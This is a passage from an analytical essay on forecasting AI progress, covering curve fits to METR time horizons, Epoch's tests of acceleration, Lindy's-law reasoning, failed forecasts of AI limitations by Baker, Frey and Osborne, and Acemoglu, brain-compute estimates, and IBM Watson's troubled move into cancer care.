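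Logarithms are the better choice because the horizon has grown from seconds to hours and METR's errors are roughly proportional to it. Fitting raw minutes gives more weight to recent models, which may be reasonable for someone who cares only about the next few months. But a comparison between curves is fair only if all of them are fitted to minimise the same kind of error. Ge and colleagues list this among their limitations.

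### What later models did to the curve

The Wharton curve implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, because an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, and the best horizons were about 100 minutes at this curve's turning point in June 2025. METR had already estimated a horizon above that ceiling, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but this model was not among the 15 in the analysis.

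METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper. The model's time horizon was 719 minutes, about three and a half times the implied ceiling. METR's move to a new task suite had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and Opus 4.5's by 11 percent, so the move can't account for a gap that large. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

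These results rule out that particular curve but not S-curves in general, because a new fit would place the turning point later and the ceiling higher. The model with base and reasoning is harder to dismiss. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so it also underestimated Opus 4.6, but that result came before its predicted plateau. METR found in November that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, which is evidence against a general plateau in the summer.

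Ge and colleagues wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own". They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, though they called continued exponential growth plausible. They were right that there was little evidence to favor the exponential over other curves, but the next forecasting error was in the opposite direction from the one they warned about.

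### Whether the data can settle the shape

METR first estimates a horizon for each model and then fits a trend through the horizons. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis posted in 2026, estimates the difficulty of each task, the ability of each model and the growth of ability over time at the same time. It uses METR's newer suite and models up to GPT-5.2.

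The re-analysis compares four shapes for how ability grows over time. If ability rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic and power-law shapes allow faster growth, and in the fourth, ability levels off. All four predict the existing results almost equally well. The next table gives the average date when each reaches a horizon of one working month and one of 125 working years, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

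| Growth of the time horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Faster, quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Faster, power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval assumes that its own curve is right, so no single row shows the full uncertainty. The predicted dates from the three growing curves differ by less than a year for the nearer milestone and by two and a half years for the farther one. The curve that levels off differs more from these three, and the data provide almost no basis for choosing between it and them. The re-analysis also included a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but fitting it to the data did not change the initial estimate of that date.

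Fisher and Severini describe a much older forecast of that kind, made in the 1900s by the American historian Henry Adams. He started from the doubling of coal extraction, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that only steady exponential growth, or something slightly faster, was likely to fit the whole record back to GPT-2. The author then added the older models. The overall result was similar, but the trend had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. METR staff disputed another claim in the post, that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long. A statistician working with METR had built a similar model and found that the horizons were about half as long as they should be. He suspected that the two models differed in how they treated tasks without measured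 human times.

Future task suites could also create kinks in the trend. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty for AI may rise less steadily with length on tasks longer than today's. If 50-hour tasks were hardly more difficult than 20-hour ones, horizons would jump even if AI improved at a constant pace. If they were much more difficult, steady progress would look like the top of an S-curve.

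### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses the kink directly. It uses four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves to the results up to a given date and scored their predictions for the next six months. It then moved the date forward and repeated the process. This is a harder test than the one in the Wharton paper because it scores the curves only on data that were not used to fit them.

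On the first three measures, progress had sped up. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For METR's horizon, each line represents exponential growth, with a shorter doubling time for reasoning models. Several curves that accelerate smoothly did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on an exact growth rate.

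WeirdML showed no speed-up. It allows models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up might be hard to detect. The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, so someone forecasting another kind of work has less reason to use the faster rate.

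None of the eight curves on Epoch's list is an S-curve, and six of them can only continue at a steady rate or accelerate. The other two could have bent downward if that had fit the data better, but they didn't. This is good evidence that progress had not slowed by early 2026, but the test was not designed to find an approaching ceiling.

Epoch and the Wharton researchers both see a change in the trend when reasoning models arrived. Epoch's best-fitting description extends the new, faster line, while Wharton's Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a one-time gain that will run out. *METR Time Horizons* takes a middle position, arguing that growth will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, is the main way of training it to reason. A company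 can multiply a small budget for it tenfold in a year, but not one that already takes up much of the company's computing. Later results can test this argument because it gives a cause and a rough date for the slowdown.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten, responding to people who dismiss AI forecasts by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. He agrees that no process can grow forever but denies that this shows when growth will stop. His main example of a turning point predicted too early is the Wharton curve, and he also gives two older examples.

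Alexander shows a chart in which birth rates keep falling while each new United Nations projection has them levelling off almost at once. Another chart, by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra, compares actual solar installations with successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*. Each edition projected that yearly installations would level off, but they kept growing. Alexander attributes the publication to a "World Energy Organization", but the International Energy Agency publishes it.

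The agency describes its projections as scenarios based on stated policies, not as forecasts, and the UN builds in a partial recovery from very low birth rates because some countries have had one. Both sets of projections were still poor guides for anyone who read them as predictions. But Alexander chose these examples because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often predictions of a plateau are right. His own post includes a counterexample in the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stuck at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

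For people who don't trust any detailed model of AI progress, he suggests Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will typically last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning is that an observer has no grounds for thinking they are looking at any special moment in the trend's life. If every moment is equally likely, the chance that a trend of age *T* lasts at least another *t* years is

*T*/(*T* + *t*).

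Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. He gives it a 22 percent chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two years. By the same formula, it has a 41 percent chance (7/17) of lasting at least ten more. The median remaining life is seven years. The mean is infinite because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long lives, so the era will last another seven years "on average" only if that refers to the median.

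The answer depends on when the trend began.

| Trend, with assumed starting date | Age in 2026 | Ends within two years | Lasts ten more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth with reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 50% | 17% |
| Scaling of language models, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 41% |
| Rapid growth of training compute, 2010 | 16 | 11% | 62% |
| Cheaper computing, 1910 | 116 | 2% | 92% |

All four dates are defensible, but they belong to different trends. Alexander writes that a trend's age should be counted from the last change in its shape. If Epoch is right about the break in 2024, his rule gives the present pace a 17 percent chance of lasting ten years, rather than 41 percent.

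The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. Few people watched AI charts in 2019 and many do now, so most observers are seeing the trend after it became impressive. If trends attract the most attention shortly before they end, the formula is too optimistic. Alexander assumes that trend lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, but says he doesn't know what that would even mean for AI. A steeper Pareto distribution that squares the survival probabilities would cut the chance of the trend lasting another ten years from 41 percent to 17 percent.

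An "end" in this rule means any change of shape, including a speed-up. METR's seven-month doubling trend, for example, ended when horizons began to double faster. The 59 percent chance that the trend will end within ten years therefore covers both speed-ups and slowdowns.

The rule is meant for someone who knows nothing about the cause of a trend, and Astral Codex Ten recommends studying the cause wherever possible. The airspeed record, for example, had been rising for about 70 years when it reached its present level in 1976, so the rule would have given it an 88 percent chance of rising for another ten. An engineer who knew the limits of the engines, or an economist who knew that no government would pay for better ones, could have made a much better forecast. AI forecasters have similar information about budgets, chips and electricity. That information makes the chance of ten more years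 of growth in compute at the present rate much lower than 41 percent, though it doesn't show what new methods might add.

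## Forecasting tasks that present systems cannot do

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend only for tasks that AI can already do at least a little. Four days after the last Watson broadcast, Baker (2011) listed in *‘Watson’ has serious limitations*, published in the *Pittsburgh Tribune-Review*, what the machine could not do at all: have new ideas, form theories, crack jokes, tell a story or hold a conversation.

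The journalist Stephen Baker had watched the project for a year and written a book about it, so he knew how fast Watson had improved at answering clues. Three years earlier, Watson had spent nearly two hours on a clue about a French bacteriologist and responded with the title of a film about cannibals. Baker hedged, writing that new ideas were uniquely human "at least for now". But he expected people to adapt by focusing on work at which the human brain excels and leaving the rest to machines. A career planned that way depended on machines remaining unable to do the things on his list.

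### Baker's list since 2011

The clearest change is in conversation. ChatGPT, which answers questions in ordinary language, drew the world's attention in late 2022, according to Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a test that Watson could not have taken, in which judges chatted by text with a person and a program for only five minutes. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the person 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a character, and 36 percent of the time when it wasn't.

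The New Atlantis writer had expected humour to be about the last thing AI would achieve. In 2024 the psychologists Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz gave the same joke-writing tasks to people who weren't comedians and to ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. Raters found ChatGPT's jokes funnier than those of most participants.

Chatbots can already write stories, so the open question is how good those stories are. Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked trained writers and AI models for passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages to those of ordinary chatbots, but they preferred the AI passages when the model had extra training on an author's complete works. Passages this short provide little evidence of whether a model can sustain a plot.

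Theories are harder to score. In 2025 the microbiologist José Penadés asked a Google research system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. His team had worked out the answer but not yet published it, and the system's top suggestion matched it. However, the team had already published part of the idea in an earlier paper.

The evidence on whether AI can produce good new ideas is mixed. Chenglei Si and colleagues found in 2024 that expert reviewers rated an AI's research proposals as more novel than those of human researchers when they did not know which were which. Other researchers then carried out proposals of both kinds, and the ratings of the AI's proposals fell more than those of the human ones. METR's staff also found nothing useful in the evaluations that models designed for them in 2026.

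AI now has all five abilities to some degree, though it is much better at some than at others. GPT-3 could already write passable short stories and keep up a rambling conversation in 2020, so a forecaster who assumed in 2011 that the list would still hold in 2021 would have been wrong by 2020.

Baker's favourite clue shows how such a mistake happens. Watson failed to answer "Look in this direction and you'll see the wainscoting", and Baker thought that only a contestant with a body was likely to find the response, "down". But wainscoting is panelling on the lower part of a wall, and a program can learn that from text. Baker attributed the failure to the lack of a body, which was true of every computer, when the cause may have been a weakness in Watson's method.

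### Why a zero cannot be extended

A straight line through a series of zero scores stays at zero, and so does a compounding forecast, because it multiplies zero by a growth factor. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't help, since the log-odds of a zero score is minus infinity. An S-curve can fit the zeros whether scores are about to rise or will stay near zero for decades.

Suppose two systems each gain 1.5 in log-odds a year on the same kind of task. System A starts at −8 and system B at −20.

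| Years from now | A's success rate | B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| 4 | 12% | under 0.001% |
| 6 | 73% | 0.002% |
| 8 | 98% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.7% |

On a test of 100 tasks, both systems would almost certainly score zero today. A score of zero out of 100 shows only that the true success rate is probably below 3 percent. A has about an even chance of scoring zero again in two years, yet it masters the tasks within ten years, while B makes little progress.

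Composite indices such as Epoch's have the same problem, because they can't estimate how hard a test is until some model gets part of it right. Forecasters can sometimes detect small improvements by giving partial credit or adding easier versions of the task. Without such a test, people tend to assume that machines will always score zero. That assumption is usually harmless in a one-year forecast, but a system like A could go from useless to reliable within ten years.

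### Erdil's argument and his four cases

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that forecasters should choose their method by whether AI already has some minimal competence at a task. If it does, extrapolation is often the more reliable guide to the rate of progress. If it doesn't, he recommends estimating the task's intrinsic difficulty from the computing, data and feedback a machine would need to learn it. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do. If he is right, forecasters who only extrapolate will badly underestimate AI's progress over the next decade.

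Erdil illustrates the failure of extrapolation with four cases, and they don't all support him equally well.

His example of a long forecast is *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson guessed that AI had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without speeding up, and a few veterans at a conference roughly agreed. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson concluded that there was probably "at least a century to go" if progress continued at current rates.

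This is a straight-line forecast, and its weakest part is the unit, because nobody can measure a percentage of the way to human ability. If the experts had in mind a quantity that compounds, 5 percent would be only between four and five doublings from the goal. Hanson kept collecting answers for years, and some didn't fit the first ones. Claire Cardie put progress in language processing at 20 percent in 2013, and in 2016 Henry Kautz reported 10 percent for language, with a noticeable acceleration in the previous five years. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that surveys asking for a date got answers of thirty or forty years, so the wording of the question could matter more than what the experts knew.

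Hanson asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years before, to stop respondents from picking areas that had since done well. This is a sensible guard against bias, but it leaves out any ability that nobody had thought of as a field. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counts about 15 experts in the survey and adds that some subfields important to general AI may not exist yet.

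Erdil is less fair to Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). He quotes their remark that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency, and treats it as their forecast. But they go on to argue that large datasets were already carrying computers beyond tasks that follow rules, and they anticipate programs that learn to write other programs from a human specification. They also estimate that 47 percent of US employment is at risk, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that computers had stopped improving.

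They did make the kind of mistake Erdil describes, but elsewhere. They named three abilities that computers were unlikely to acquire in the next decade or two: handling irregular objects, creativity and social intelligence. They included creativity because they thought people would first have to state their creative values clearly enough to put them in a program. Language models avoided this by learning from examples and from people's ratings. Persuasion was one of their examples of social intelligence, and by 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had found that GPT-4, given a few facts about its opponent, was usually more persuasive than people in short online debates. Their caution about handling objects has held up better. They were too optimistic about truck driving, which they thought would soon be automated but is still mostly done by people.

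The 47 percent estimate is also based on a fixed level of AI ability. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, labelled 70 occupations by hand and used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702. For each of the 70, they asked whether the "state of the art" equipment of 2013 could do the job if it had enough data.

Erdil's third case is *Prediction Machines*, a book in which the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. Erdil says that generative AI overturned this view. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) disagree, and maintain in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* that tools that write and draw are prediction engines too. Their description is right, since a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, but it is much less useful as a forecast. Someone who heard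 the phrase "prediction machine" in 2018 would more likely have thought of credit scoring than of writing programs, and if writing a program counts as prediction, the phrase rules out almost nothing.

The last case is a 2016 table of what AI could do, by Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu. Erdil notes that it omits question answering, programming, mathematics and image generation. But *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016) described the present and allowed that a breakthrough might come, so the table isn't a failed forecast. Ng's rule of thumb for executives was that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". The table is still good evidence of how much such a list can change in nine years.

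Frey and Osborne's own paper contains a better example for Erdil's argument. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane considered a driver turning left across oncoming traffic. They thought the turn depended on too many things at once for anyone to work out the rules a driver follows. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Levy and Murnane may have been right about the rules, but Google relied heavily on detailed maps and sensor data. The two economists had ruled out automating the turn because they saw no way to do it with the method they knew.

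### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Erdil's main target is the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates AI's effect on the economy by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Erdil reconstructs the inputs as follows:

1. Language models could take over about 20 percent of US tasks, weighted by wages.
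2. About 23 percent of those tasks are worth automating at the prices involved, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. AI saves 30 percent of the labour cost on each of them. Labour is about half of the total cost, so the total falls by 15 percent.

The gain is therefore

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7 percent

over ten years. Erdil's own version comes to 0.8 percent, because a 15 percent fall in cost lets the same money buy 17.6 percent more.

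This is a rise in productivity, meaning what the economy produces from the same labour and equipment, although Erdil calls it a rise in output. Output can grow more than productivity if firms also invest in new equipment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, gives Acemoglu's current figures as 0.55 percent for productivity and 1 to 1.5 percent for gross domestic product.

The 20 percent share is the input that holds AI ability fixed. It comes from a 2023 study of which tasks language models could help with, so a task that no such model could do counts as zero for the whole decade. The next table shows the effect of increasing that share, first alone and then with the other inputs.

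| Tasks AI could take over | 23% worth automating, 15% saving | 50% worth automating, 15% saving | 50% worth automating, 30% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 40% | 1.4% | 3% | 6% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 4.5% | 9% |
| 100% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Even if AI could do every task in the economy, the gain would be only 3.5 percent if nothing else changed. Erdil's criticism of the first input is right, but correcting that input alone still gives a modest forecast. The large gains are in the last column, where AI has also become cheaper and better at the tasks it takes over. Both changes are plausible within ten years. The 23 percent, for example, comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm may have to pay for a system that suits its own premises, while thousands of firms can share one language model. The formula works best for small changes, and it leaves out tasks that don't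 exist yet and any effect of AI on the pace of research.

Acemoglu has defended his assumptions, and he doesn't hold ability quite as fixed as Erdil suggests. According to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*, he calls his figure of 5 percent of tasks "no more than a guesstimate" and says it allowed for AI's development through the second half of the 2020s. In a recent essay described by Inc. Russia, he argues that by the end of the decade AI should be able to do simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20 percent of the work in the US economy. Judging by how slowly electricity and computers spread, he expects firms to automate only a quarter of that work within the ten years. That share is close to the earlier 23 percent, but it is now based on slow adoption rather than cost.

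A ten-year forecast made in 2024 runs to 2034, but in Acemoglu's account nothing new becomes possible after about 2030. He expects the harder tasks to take longer because many of them need judgment and social skills, and because robots are still poor at physical work in factories and on building sites. He told Digital Today that a job combines many tasks, 30 for an X-ray technician, so a tool that does a few of them doesn't replace the worker. He has also dictated to his computer since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. One version of his software had a claimed accuracy of 99 percent, but errors in the other 1 percent can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every letter.

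These points apply more to tasks that AI does imperfectly than to tasks it can't do at all. In 2024 Acemoglu reasoned more directly from present systems in Time's *The Case for a “Wait-and-See” Approach to AI*. He predicted that no occupation would disappear by 2030, citing both slow adoption and technical limits, and said that "current AI" could not replace financial analysts or paralegals. By his own account, models have since advanced faster than he expected. He thinks the forecast is broadly holding anyway, because there are still few ready-made applications that firms can easily adopt and that change how they produce things. But little effect in the first two years of ten would also be consistent with a much larger effect later.

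Verschuere and Cameron (2026), in *What Economists Are Missing About AI*, make Erdil's complaint about economists in general. They attribute the wide range of forecasts partly to models based on what AI can do now rather than on how quickly it spreads and how much of a job it can eventually do. Using their framework, they estimate a long-run output gain of about $2 trillion and a loss of about 20 million American jobs. The output gain is several times larger than Acemoglu's estimate, but it is not tied to a ten-year period.

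### Reasoning from the human brain

For tasks at zero, Erdil starts from the fact that human brains can do them. Whatever a brain uses must be enough, so he lists what a machine would need to match it, counting computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic:

- **Running:** about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate of what the brain does.
- **Training:** about 10²⁴ FLOP, since a person has lived roughly a billion seconds by the age of 30.
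- **Method:** a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, because the genome has to contain it. Finding it should take far less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP, a physical limit on how much useful computing evolution could have done.
- **Data:** as much as a person takes in while growing up.

Erdil thinks that on most tasks developers lack only the method. To estimate the chance of finding it, he assumes that each tenfold increase in the computing spent on the search is equally likely to succeed. He estimates that developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP by 2025 and would use a thousand times as much by 2030. That is three tenfold increases out of the 15 to 19 that remain before 10⁴⁵ FLOP, so the chance is between 3/19 and 3/15, or 16 to 20 percent. Erdil takes 20 percent and halves it because the model may be wrong, which leaves a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He argues that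 the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

Kurzweil had used a simpler version in 1999. According to Erdil, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second, assumed that chips would keep improving as they had, and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

Dates of this kind depend heavily on the estimate of how much computation the brain does. A 2020 review by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith found that most methods gave between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom, or about 13 doublings. At the rate of improvement Epoch measured for graphics processors, it would take 33 years before a budget that buys the bottom of the range could buy the top. Erdil's estimate of the search is even less certain. If evolution's work came to 10³⁵ FLOP, ten billion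 times less than his limit, three tenfold steps from 10³⁰ would give a 60 percent chance instead of 20 percent. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and every tenfold step is assumed to be equally likely because there is no evidence for a better assumption.

The other weakness is that having enough computing power doesn't provide the right algorithms. Watson's 90 servers could perform about 80 trillion operations a second, so by Erdil's figure a dozen Watsons would have had as much computing power as a brain, but nobody thinks they could have told a joke. Leading models passed Erdil's training threshold in about 2023 but still fall short of people in many areas, which he takes as evidence that their algorithms are worse. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* gives the same reason for doubting forecasts based on hardware trends, since software appears to be a substantial bottleneck. Allen's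 complexity brake argument explains why that bottleneck might last.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) raised this objection, pointing out that biologists had known the complete wiring of a worm's 302 neurons for about thirty years, yet a project to simulate the worm was less than half finished. He added that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. The principle still holds, but the programming example was out of date within a few years, and models now complete programming tasks that take skilled people hours. Brooks knew that the present is a poor guide to the distant future. He noted that the US military built GPS to aim bombs, and that its designers never imagined it would help farmers choose seed for each part of a field.

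Brooks's warning about the opposite mistake applies more to Erdil's approach than to extrapolating any curve. When a future technology is far enough from anything that exists, people stop seeing its limits. Brooks compares such a technology to magic, because no evidence can count against claims about it. The claim that "AI will be able to do whatever a brain does" is hard to refute in any given year. A forecaster who reasons from the brain should name a task and a date, so that the forecast can be proved wrong.

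Erdil's approach predicts which tasks AI should master sooner. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, but hardly any time to refine scientific reasoning. AI should therefore match people in scientific reasoning, where it also has plenty of text to learn from, before it matches them in handling objects. The 2023 study behind Acemoglu's 20 percent figure instead treated the need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would be hard for language models. Frey and Osborne, like Erdil, expected handling objects to be hard to automate, and a robotics researcher told Hanson in 2014 that robotic grasping had come less than 1 percent of the way to human ability in twenty years. Erdil's way of judging difficulty is wrong if robots learn to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen before AI can plan and interpret a new experiment without help.

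## From a capable system to a useful product

An AI system can gain an ability on schedule but have little effect until someone turns it into a product that people want to use. In the years after the *Jeopardy!* match, IBM and its partners expected Watson to keep improving and to succeed in medicine as it had on television. They expected too much progress, whereas a fixed-ability forecast expects too little, and the mistake cost IBM billions of dollars.

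### IBM's figures for a faster, smaller Watson

In February 2013 IBM, the health insurer WellPoint and New York's Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center launched the first commercial products based on Watson. Their joint announcement, Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, claimed that Watson's performance had improved by 240 percent since the match, that its physical requirements had fallen by 75 percent, and that it could now run on a single server. The last two claims conflict, since cutting 90 servers by 75 percent leaves about 22.

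IBM went further in a January 2014 announcement that HPCwire reprinted, claiming that Watson was now 24 times faster and 90 percent smaller, about the size of three stacked pizza boxes. IBM also called it "smarter with a 2,400 percent improvement in performance", which looks like the same speed figure written as a percentage. eWeek's *IBM Launches $1B Watson Business Unit* covered the same launch but gave the old figures of 240 and 75 percent, so it isn't clear how much had changed in eleven months.

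Taken at face value, the two announcements imply that Watson went from 3.4 to 24 times its original speed in those eleven months, doubling about every four months. Neither announcement included a score on any test of Watson's answers. Someone could have used the trend to forecast Watson's speed, but not whether its answers would help a doctor.

### Ten years in medicine

IBM began its medical work with WellPoint in 2011, according to the trade magazine MM+M. IBM executives had hoped to have a physician's assistant ready within 18 months, by August 2012. Their error was small for a product forecast. The cancer product came out six months after that date, and the first two medical groups to adopt it were only about to start testing it.

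People close to the project then made bolder forecasts. WellPoint expected that by the end of 2013 more than 1,600 healthcare providers would be using another Watson product, which checked treatment requests against the insurer's policies. In June of that year its chief medical officer, Samuel Nussbaum, predicted that Watson's impact over the next few years would be revolutionary. SiliconANGLE's *Watson in Healthcare Goes Live at Memorial Sloan-Kettering, WellPoint* (2013) went further and suggested that Watson might become a mandatory part of medical practice worldwide within the decade. That forecast assumed that a system in its first months of use would work, that hospitals everywhere would buy it and that doctors would follow its advice.

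IBM invested heavily on similar assumptions. In January 2014 it set up a Watson Group with about 2,000 staff and more than $1 billion, according to Intelligence Community News' *IBM expects its new Watson Group to deliver profound cognitive innovations*. In 2015 it created a separate business, Watson Health, and Fortune (2015) reported that about 700 people would work at its new site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. IBM spent more than $4 billion on companies with medical data, according to a 2021 *New York Times* article excerpted in Slashdot's *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*.

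The best-known failure was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. In October 2013 the hospital and IBM presented the Oncology Expert Advisor, a program meant to read patients' records and medical research and help doctors choose treatments (The Texas Tribune, 2013). The project missed deadlines and changed focus several times, and the planned trials at other hospitals never happened. MD Anderson shut it down in September 2016. It had cost $62.1 million, including $39.2 million paid to IBM and $21.2 million to the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system*.

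Accounts of the cause differ. University auditors found that the project's managers had not followed the rules for awarding contracts, and Dworetzky (2017), in *MD Anderson puts IBM Watson project on hold*, attributes the break to the business arrangement rather than IBM's technology. According to MM+M, IBM maintained that the program agreed with experts 90 percent of the time and could have been deployed. But Advisory Board (2021), a healthcare research firm, reports that Watson struggled to read the hospital's new electronic records system. Both accounts could be right if the program worked on prepared cases and failed on live records. To predict in 2013 whether MD Anderson's doctors would be using Watson four years later, a forecaster would have had to consider purchasing rules and records software as well as accuracy.

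Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering, did reach hospitals. More than 50 had agreements to use it by September 2017, according to an investigation by the medical news site STAT, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. By July 2018 IBM counted 230 (Advisory Board, 2018). Had the number kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would have reached about 1,000 by mid-2019. In a press article that Low (2018) reposted on his blog, an IBM executive said revenue from the company's cancer products had been doubling every year, but he would not disclose the amount.

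By a rough estimate, IBM had earned between $17 million and $84 million in fees from the system by 2018, plus some consulting revenue. The system had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients by then, according to an IBM statement in Healthcare Dive, and IBM typically charged between $200 and $1,000 per patient. Revenue could therefore have doubled every year and still been tiny compared with the investment.

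In July 2018 STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of Watson for Oncology's recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect". By 2021 IBM had dropped it and a related product for analysing cancer genes. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics products to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative.

IBM also tried to turn Watson into a tutor. In October 2016 it announced a partnership with the publisher Pearson to build one that would talk college students through their coursework. Satya Nitta, who led IBM's research on tutoring, later said that his team had underestimated how hard it is to keep students engaged.

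The Watson name has outlived most of these products. Since 2023 IBM has sold watsonx, a set of tools that companies use to build and run their own AI, including language models. The name already covered several different things in 2015, when Watson's research director, Eric Brown, described Watson in IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* as a collection of technologies that IBM combined differently for each customer.

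### Why success at *Jeopardy!* did not carry over

A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short official response, so Watson's developers could see at once whether a change had helped, but cancer treatment often has no agreed answer. STAT's reporters watched three oncologists from Memorial Sloan Kettering teach Watson what to recommend when bladder cancer persists after six rounds of chemotherapy. The oncologists had to sort the treatments into recommended, alternative and not recommended, although one of them complained that they had little evidence. Watson learned their preferences, and its training was not based on which patients had lived longer.

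The accuracy figures for Watson for Oncology were not comparable to its precision on quiz clues, because most studies measured how often it agreed with a hospital's own doctors. The rate was about 33 percent in an unpublished Danish study and as high as 96 percent for some cancers in other countries. A system that improves on doctors' decisions will score lower on this measure than one that only repeats them. When STAT investigated Watson for Oncology, more than three years after it went on sale, IBM had published no studies of how it affected doctors or patients.

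People had to write the answers used to train Watson because medicine had no ready-made set. WellPoint's nurses spent more than 14,700 hours training the insurer's version. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, nearly six years of work had covered only seven types of cancer by September 2017, and some of the training soon went out of date. The hospital's lead trainer, Mark Kris, told STAT that one conference presentation had changed the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week, much faster than anyone could retrain the system. IBM did speed up, though. It had promised to cover 12 cancers by the end of 2017 and claimed 13 by July 2018.

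Patients' records were also difficult for Watson to process. Watson received its *Jeopardy!* clues as clean text, but a medical record can run to hundreds of pages of abbreviations, shorthand and mistakes. Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, told STAT that teaching a machine to read one was "a lot harder than anyone thought". Neil Mehta, a physician at the Cleveland Clinic, was developing a version of Watson that could reason about a patient's illness, and he needed a second project to convert the records into a form the software could use. At one Florida hospital, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering patients' details by hand.

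Even with perfectly readable records, there might not have been enough patients to learn from. Chin wanted Watson to find groups of patients who respond unusually well or badly to a treatment, but she thought a hospital's 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether a tumour has a certain mutation, would divide those patients into 1,024 groups with an average of about ten patients each, and the patients in a group may have had several different treatments.

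The right treatment can also depend on the country. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Doctors in Taiwan often give lower doses than Americans do, and a hospital in Thailand follows Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. Hospitals could adapt Watson to local practice, but the manager of the Thai programme said his doctors saw little point in a system that repeated their own advice.

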